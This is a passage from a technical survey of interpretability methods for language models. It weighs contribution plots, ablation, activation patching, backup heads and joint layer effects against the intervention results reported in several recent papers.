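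The argument for the total effect is that a bar includes output that doesn't survive to the end. Most of what L0H2 writes is gone two layers later, but its bar counts all of it. McGrath and colleagues also accept this point, and say that an output is hard to interpret from its direct effect alone when later MLPs will partly undo it. Rushing and Nanda give a practical reason to keep using ablation. Researchers looking for a circuit mainly need to know whether a head belongs in it, and a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. Partial repair will rarely hide those few, though it can lead to wrong decisions about borderline heads.

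The conflict between intact and altered networks is sharper for replacement than for erasure. A layer that erases a contribution does so in the ordinary run, so a total effect of zero reflects a cancellation that also happens without intervention. The bar therefore overstates what the component does for the output. A layer that replaces a contribution writes nothing in the ordinary run, so the bar correctly identifies the component that wrote the answer, even though the ablation shows that the model could have produced the answer without it. Recording the later bars before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did, shows which case applies.

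### What theories of actual causation add

Replacement creates a problem that philosophers call preemption, in which one sufficient cause operates and prevents another from operating. Suppose a building has a backup generator that starts when the mains supply fails. The mains keeps the lights on, but they would have stayed on without it. A "but-for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different without the suspected cause, therefore fails to identify the mains as a cause. Preemption differs from overdetermination, in which several sufficient causes all operate at once. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and argues that methods based on ablation probably miss many causes.

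McGrath and colleagues suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality might determine which component deserves the credit, but they do not apply it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a version of the theory that allows some other variables to be held at their actual values when testing whether something is a cause. If the generator is held off, as it actually was, cutting the mains turns out the lights, so the mains is a cause. In the replacement example, holding $f$ at 0 and setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0. This is the intervention that defines a direct effect, so here the theory gives the same result as the bar.

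The test's result doesn't always match the difference plot. The test permits holding other variables fixed but does not require it, so the embedding in the three-layer toy model counts as a cause of the preference for Paris even though it has no bar in the plot.

In the erasure case, the output is 0. If $x$ becomes 0 while $f$ stays at −3, the output becomes −3, so by this test $x$ is a cause of the output being 0. But the test relies on a state in which the eraser subtracts something that no component wrote, so the result is weak evidence about whether $x$ matters to the model. The theory also gives a yes-or-no answer rather than the sizes that a plot compares.

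Its treatment of such cases is disputed. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defends holding other values fixed as a way to keep the imagined situation close to the actual one. But it also finds an anomaly in how the theory Halpern developed with Judea Pearl separates preemption from overdetermination.

### Removing several components together

Ablating components together can reveal a replacement that ablating each one alone does not. In the example with $u = 3$, zeroing either component alone doesn't change the output, but zeroing both lowers it by 3.

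*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 small reduces that name's 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. Scoring heads one at a time in the intact model can miss such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head that does nothing useful.

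Their method therefore measures each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after the removal of the main heads. If $\delta_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating head $u$ in the intact model, $\delta_{u|S}$ is the change after the removal of the set $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, the score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

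This score also separates the two mechanisms in the small example. The replacement has a positive score because zeroing it has no effect at first but a large effect after $x$ is gone. The eraser has a negative score because zeroing it has a large effect at first but no effect after $x$ is gone.

In GPT-2 small, the score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check whether removing any three heads would expose the same backups, Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three that did similar damage. The score then ranked a known backup above another head only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When they removed the main heads but kept the highest-scoring heads at their original outputs, the correct name's lead dropped sharply, which confirms that those heads had been compensating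 for the removed ones.

The analyst has to know which components to remove first. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination, because one can remove the components already found and look for others that then begin to matter. With overdetermination, it may not be clear which components to remove first, and trying every combination soon takes a lot of computation. The 37 bars of the gemma-2b plot form 666 pairs and 7,770 groups of three.

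A joint ablation also can't show which component wrote the answer in the original run. If removing either of two heads does nothing but removing both changes the answer, one head may have been dormant, or each may have been writing enough to decide the answer on its own. The bars from the intact run can help distinguish these cases, because a dormant head has a bar near zero, while two heads that both push strongly toward the answer have tall bars.

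## How well contribution scores predict the effects of interventions

A component's bar can differ from its total effect because later components erase, replace or build on what it writes. Several papers from 2026 give evidence on how much this matters in practice: they score many parts of a model, intervene on them, and compare the results. Most of them use scores other than the bars of direct logit attribution, so their results apply only partly to contribution plots.

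### Scores and patching effects for 1,024 heads

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, developed a score that includes indirect effects. Their method carries the target token's unembedding vector backward through the model, holding activations at their values from the ordinary run and replacing nonlinear steps with linear approximations. This gives an "effective target" at each depth, the direction in which a vector written there would raise the token's logit, directly or through later layers. A component's score is the dot product of its output with this direction. If only the direct route counted, the effective target would be the unembedding vector, and the score would match the bar in an ordinary contribution plot, apart from the final normalization.

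This score was compared with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 prompts from the name-completion task. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the heads, was 0.39. The ordinary correlation, which compares the sizes of the two measurements, was 0.80. Among the heads with a real causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed.

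The overall rank correlation is low mainly because about 900 of the heads have negligible effects. Their order is mostly noise, but it counts as much as the order of the heads that matter. Suppose a score ranked the other 124 heads perfectly and shuffled the 900, which occupy one unbroken stretch of the ranking. The expected rank correlation would be

$$1 - \frac{900^3 - 900}{1024^3 - 1024} \approx 0.32$$

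A value of 0.39 is therefore compatible with an excellent ranking of the important heads.

The figure of 0.905 is of limited use to an analyst who has only the scores, because identifying the heads in that group requires the patching results. The group also excludes any head with a high score and no effect, so the figure leaves out the kind of mistake an analyst most needs to know about. The 70% overlap between the two top-20 lists is a more practical measure. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads, 14 were also among the 20 with the largest effects.

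This evidence comes from one task and one model, and the bars in ordinary contribution plots may predict intervention effects less well because they omit indirect effects, which were large in the early layers that McGrath and colleagues ablated. The score also measures only a single token's logit, so it misses heads that help the right answer by lowering the logits of competing tokens, a limitation Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge. Scoring the difference between the right answer's logit and one competitor's would capture heads that lower that competitor's logit, but not heads that lower only those of other tokens.

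### Why removing the top-ranked components is an easy test

A common way to validate a score is to remove the components it ranks highest and see whether the prediction collapses. Jantsch and colleagues did this with heads and neurons together, setting more and more of them to zero. They also ran the opposite test, keeping only the top-ranked components. The following results are for factual prompts, and each number is the area under the curve of the correct token's probability.

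| Ranking | Top-ranked removed (lower is better) | Only top-ranked kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.77 | 27.55 |
| Neurons by activation | 0.37 | 27.58 |
| Gradient | 0.28 | 27.62 |
| Length of output | 0.06 | 67.25 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00 | 81.39 |
| Heads by activation | 0.66 | 93.43 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 0.00 | 123.50 |

Every ranking except the random one passes the removal test almost perfectly. Yet two of them, those based on the gradient and the activation of neurons, do no better than chance when the model keeps only the components they rank highest. These rankings may find components that the model needs for any prediction. A collapse in performance after removing the top-ranked components is therefore weak evidence for a score, unless removing the top components from other sensible rankings does clearly less damage or the model can still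 do unrelated tasks after the same removal.

The comparison doesn't include a ranking by direct contribution. On the name-completion task, ranking heads by activation did slightly better than Layer-wise Target Propagation when the two tests were combined, scoring 92.92 against 86.87.

### Retrieval heads ranked by what they write

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) used a score much closer to an ordinary bar in a contribution plot. They studied how models find a sentence, called the needle, in a long text when the question shares few or no words with the needle. In their example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" in the needle and writes toward "Yuki", the name that answers the question.

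For each head and each position *j* in the text, let $\phi_j$ be the dot product of the answer token's unembedding vector with what the head carries from that position. With *n* tokens in the needle and *N* in the whole text, the head's score on one answer token is

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

They average this over answer tokens and prompts. If the second sum had a plus sign and no factor in front, *S* would be the head's bar without the final normalization. To use invented numbers, if a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text supplies 4.7 and the rest of the text supplies 58.3, the head's bar would be 63.0. Its score would be 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47, because the factor reduces 58.3 to 0.23.

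To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of the top-ranked heads with average queries. A query is the vector that determines where a head attends from the current position. With an average query, the head still writes an output, but the query no longer directs its attention according to the question. An appendix on the software instead describes setting the queries to zero, which would spread the head's attention evenly. They then scored how well the model's answers to 800 new prompts matched the correct ones, from 0 to 1.

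Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 when intact, 0.321 with its top 5 heads altered, and 0.000 with its top 50 altered. Altering 50 heads chosen by an older method, which selects heads that attend to the token the model produces next, left a score of 0.292. Altering random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. In five of the six models tested, altering the top 50 heads brought the score close to zero, while recall of memorized facts and simple arithmetic stayed near their usual level. The models evidently don't need these heads for everything they do, which makes the result more convincing than the drop in score alone.

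Gema and colleagues also altered the 50 heads with the lowest scores, all of them negative, and this did no more harm than altering random heads. They describe these heads as having equally large absolute contributions to the answer, drawn mostly from text outside the needle. This comparison addresses a possible objection that the test is circular, because disabling heads that write toward the answer is bound to lower the answer's logit.

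If the description is right, we can learn little from the size of a contribution without knowing its source. But the scores don't establish that the description is right. Their distribution is heavily skewed, with a few large positive values and most heads close to zero, so the lowest scores are smaller in magnitude than the highest. The heads' ordinary bars could still be large, since the formula shrinks everything from outside the needle. A head can also get a negative score in another way. In the 3,000-token example, a head that collects 124.5 from outside the needle and nothing from within it scores −0.5, and so does a head that writes −0.5 from the needle and nothing from elsewhere. The second head opposes the answer, so nobody would expect altering it to harm retrieval. Reporting the bars of the bottom 50 heads alongside their scores would show how many are of each kind.

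Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time in two models, copying each head's output from an intact prompt into one where the needle was missing or scrambled. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also among the ten with the highest scores. That is still well above chance, because Qwen3-8B has more than a thousand heads. But because the overlap is small, Gema and colleagues describe the high-scoring heads as important collectively.

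The two experiments are compatible, because disabling 50 heads tests whether they are necessary as a group, while patching one head tests whether it is sufficient alone. On Gemma-3-12B, the score also picks out several heads in the first layer that patching does not. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or other heads may duplicate their effect in parallel, and the data fit both explanations.

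Ranking heads by what they write did not always work better than ranking them by attention weights. When Gema and colleagues substituted attention weights for $\phi_j$ in the same formula, the ranking was clearly worse on three models, about as good on two, and better on Gemma-3-27B once they altered 20 or more heads. With 20 heads altered, that model scored 0.118 under the attention ranking and 0.369 under the original one (lower is better).

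### Routing weights and the cost of removing a source

In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives the plain sum of all earlier outputs. Block Attention Residuals, a newer design, replaces this sum with a weighted average, whose weights the model learns to set according to the input. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether these weights measure importance. It used two models with 0.6 billion parameters and 200 prompts that list pairs, such as a name and a colour, and then ask for the partner of one name.

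The sources fall into four groups: the embedding, the current block of layers, the block completed just before it, and older blocks. To remove a source, Javadov set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so that they again summed to one, then measured the resulting drop in the log-probability of the right answer. The table shows results for the model that learned its weights in training.

| Source | Weight in attention sublayers | Cost of removal | Weight in MLP sublayers | Cost of removal |
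|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLP sublayers, the embedding has less than half the weight of the current block, but removing it lowers the answer's log probability five times as much (6.38 nats versus 1.25). Removing the embedding divides the answer's probability by about 590, and removing the current block divides it by about 3.5.

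These weights describe how a sublayer's input is mixed, but they are not direct contributions because they ignore the length and direction of the vectors in the mix. For example, a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 10 adds more than a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 2. The weights are also not tied to any particular answer token. The study therefore does not test direct logit attribution, but it is a good example of how a part of a model can have a large number attached to it without being important.

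Some of the mismatch may come from how Javadov took the measurements. The weights are averages over all layers at the last token of correctly solved prompts. The removals also applied to other tokens, and almost all the damage from removing the embedding came from the first third of the layers. Weights from those layers and from earlier positions might match the damage better. Removing a heavily weighted source also changes the other weights more. Without the current block, the other weights in the MLP sublayers grow by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 1.3 without the embedding.

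The other model is an ordinary transformer that Javadov ran through the new design with weights from a fixed formula. The formula gives the current block an average weight of 0.84, and removing that block degrades performance by 8.24, far more than removing any other source. In this model, the largest weight marks the most important source, even though the weights are the same for every prompt. Agreement in one case therefore doesn't prove that a score reflects what the model has learned.

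### Computation that needs several layers

A contribution plot gives each layer a separate bar, so it has no way to represent something that two layers produce only together. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, define this joint part exactly. Let $g_i(h)$ be what layer *i* writes when it receives the stream *h*. For two layers *i* and *j*, with *i* first, the joint part is

$$U_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

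This is the change in what layer *j* writes because layer *i* has already written. For larger sets, Kim and Lim run every subset of the layers, skipping the rest, then add and subtract the results to isolate the part that requires the whole set.

In the three-layer toy model, layer 3 writes (3, −0.5) after layer 2 has run and (3, 0) if the model skips layer 2. The difference between these outputs, (0, −0.5), is the joint part. The plot of Paris minus London shows a bar of −1 under layer 3 alone, but the entire bar comes from the joint part, because layer 3 would not affect Paris minus London without layer 2.

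Kim and Lim measured the joint parts of adjacent layers in seven Pythia, OLMo and Amber models. In the fully trained models, the joint part of two layers averaged between 0.52 and 0.80 times the length of everything the later layer wrote. This ratio of lengths can exceed 1, so it is not the share of the later layer's output that depends on its neighbour. Joint computation also grew during training. In Pythia-6.9B, the ratio for three layers rose from 0.11 to 0.54.

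To test whether the model uses the joint part, the experiment subtracted it from the residual stream and let the remaining layers run. The control subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. The effect was measured by perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Removing the joint part raised perplexity more than the control did in all 35 comparisons, which covered sets of two to six layers in all seven models. For sets of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose by a factor of 809 without the joint part and by a factor of 2.0 in the control. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B, where the factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

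Since both vectors have the same length, length cannot explain the difference. This agrees with what Csordás and colleagues saw in Llama 3.1 70B, where layers with small relative norms still had large effects. However, a random vector is a weak control because, in a stream with thousands of entries, it barely overlaps with any particular direction that later layers use. A fairer comparison would be to subtract an equally long piece of what the last layer would have written without the others.

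Kim and Lim also checked whether the joint score predicts the damage from removing a block of two to four layers. The rank correlation was positive in all 21 combinations of model and block size, but it ranged from 0.05 to 0.94. A low score can understate the damage because layers that depend little on each other can still be essential separately. In Pythia-1B, removing the pair of neighbouring layers with the weakest joint computation, which is near the start of the model, raised perplexity from 30 to 233. Removing the pair with the strongest joint computation raised it only to 91.

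### Using scores to make a shortlist

These results support using contribution scores to choose which components to test, especially when testing all of them would take too long. On long reading-comprehension prompts, Layer-wise Target Propagation took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371 seconds. On short factual prompts, they took 5 and 15 seconds. Using scores to make a shortlist is worthwhile when there are thousands of neurons to test, or heads at many positions, but unnecessary for the 37 bars of the gemma-2b plot.

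A shortlist should be longer than the number of components the analyst expects to find, because 6 of 20 were wrong even in the best comparison above. Sorting by absolute value keeps components that contribute negatively to the answer on the list. Components in early layers are worth testing regardless of the size of their bars, because most of their influence is indirect.

It also helps to test a random sample of the components left off the shortlist, because testing only the listed ones shows how many are false leads but not how many important components are missing. If 900 components were left off and 5 of a random sample of 100 have sizeable effects, the shortlist has probably missed about 45.

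Ranking by score size alone is misleading, especially in comparisons between early and late layers. A score can even be negatively correlated with causal effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the residual stream into many features, few of which are active at once. Among the features that responded strongly to one particular name as the answer to the name-completion task, the more selective ones tended to have smaller causal effects (a correlation of −0.56).

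### Do negative bars in late layers mean confusion?

*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) examines whether scrambling a model's token numbers, a way to keep prompts private that takes little computation, also hides how the model works. For comparison, Florencio and Barton plotted layer contributions for the ordinary GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, measuring the output as the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Counting layers from 0, layer 9 has the tallest positive bar, while layers 10 and 11 have negative ones. They comment that these last two layers are "potentially introducing confusion or conflicting signals".

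Most of the negative contribution comes from two heads, 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10) and 11.10. Florencio and Barton suggest these may reflect overfitting, but also note that the heads match the "negative name movers" from earlier work, which lower the logit of the correct name. Munigety calls 10.7 a backup head. These labels lead to different predictions, and we can't choose between them using a plot of the intact model.

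| Explanation of the negative bars | Test |
|---|---|
| Confusion: the heads do a job that is useful elsewhere and interferes here | Remove them and see whether accuracy on the task improves; check that they oppose the right name however large its lead |
| Copy suppression: the heads lower the logit of a name the model is about to repeat | Ablate the copying heads in layer 9 and see whether the negative bars shrink; check that the heads attend to that name |
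| Erasure: the heads remove part of the vector that layer 9 wrote | Keep layer 9's output from reaching these heads, leave their attention weights unchanged, and see whether the negative bars disappear |
| Backup: the heads replace the copying heads when those fail | Ablate the copying heads and see whether the bars become positive |
| Lower confidence: the heads prevent overconfident predictions | Remove them and see whether the loss rises on ordinary text where the model's favourite token is wrong |
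| Bias toward particular names | Swap the roles of the two names and see whether the bars change sign |

Florencio and Barton used each prompt twice, with each name as the right answer once. A fixed preference for one name would therefore largely cancel in the average, which is evidence against the last explanation.

Confusion is also hard to reconcile with the model's performance. In Munigety's test, GPT-2 small preferred the right name on every prompt, by 3.73 logits on average. The two heads reduced this lead but caused no errors. Head patching, which both papers used, confirms that head 10.7 works against the right name. It doesn't show why, because every explanation in the table predicts the same result, except for a backup that is inactive in the intact model.

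Copy suppression is the best-supported explanation because it predicts the weaker suppression that Gupta and colleagues saw in GPT-2 XL after removing copying heads. Suppression may also be how the model lowers its confidence, so both explanations could be true. The most informative missing experiment is to remove heads 10.7 and 11.10 and test the model on ordinary text. If its predictions got worse, the negative bars would reflect a mechanism that hurts performance on this task but helps in general.

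The bar for layer 10 is also a net figure, which combines head 10.7 with head 10.0. Head 10.0 has one of the three largest positive effects in Munigety's experiment. Calling the whole layer harmful overlooks this head, and removing the layer would remove both heads.

Florencio and Barton also copied the residual stream from a clean run into an altered one, one layer and position at a time. By about layer 8, restoring the stream at the last position was enough to bring back the right answer. They infer that layers 9 to 11 mostly pass on a finished result, even though their own plot gives layer 9 the largest contribution. The experiment doesn't establish that inference, because the patch restores the input to layers 9 to 11, which then do whatever they did in the clean run. It shows that the information needed to choose the name has reached the last position, but layer 9 may still have to turn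 that information into a name.

### Matching claims to evidence

Different claims about a component need different evidence, as head 9.9 in GPT-2 small shows. The head has one of the tallest positive bars on the name-completion task, so it writes toward the right name. When Munigety copied the head's output from a clean run into an altered one, the right answer regained almost exactly its lead from the clean run, so the head was sufficient in that setting. The recovery was 1.02, apparently on a scale where 1 is the full gap between the runs.

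Backup heads make up for most of the loss even when researchers remove all three main copying heads, so head 9.9 is not needed in the same sense. Munigety's features behave similarly. Ablating one feature lowered the logit of its preferred name by about 0.7, but the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen ablated at once. Head 9.9 also relies on earlier heads to select the name, because they steer its attention away from the repeated one.

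| Claim about a component | Evidence it requires | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It writes toward the token | A positive bar for that token, or a positive bar in the logit difference if the claim is that it favours the token over a rival | A long output vector or a large routing weight |
| It is needed | Ablating it, or replacing its output with one from an altered prompt, damages the answer when later layers can respond, and does more damage than the same change to control components | A tall bar, or a patch that restores the answer |
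| It is sufficient | Copying its clean output into an altered run restores the answer, on a stated set of prompts | Damage after an ablation |
| It selects the answer | Patching in its output from a matched prompt switches the model to that prompt's answer, and tracing its inputs with path patching shows that earlier components had not already made the choice | A tall bar in a late layer, even in a logit difference |
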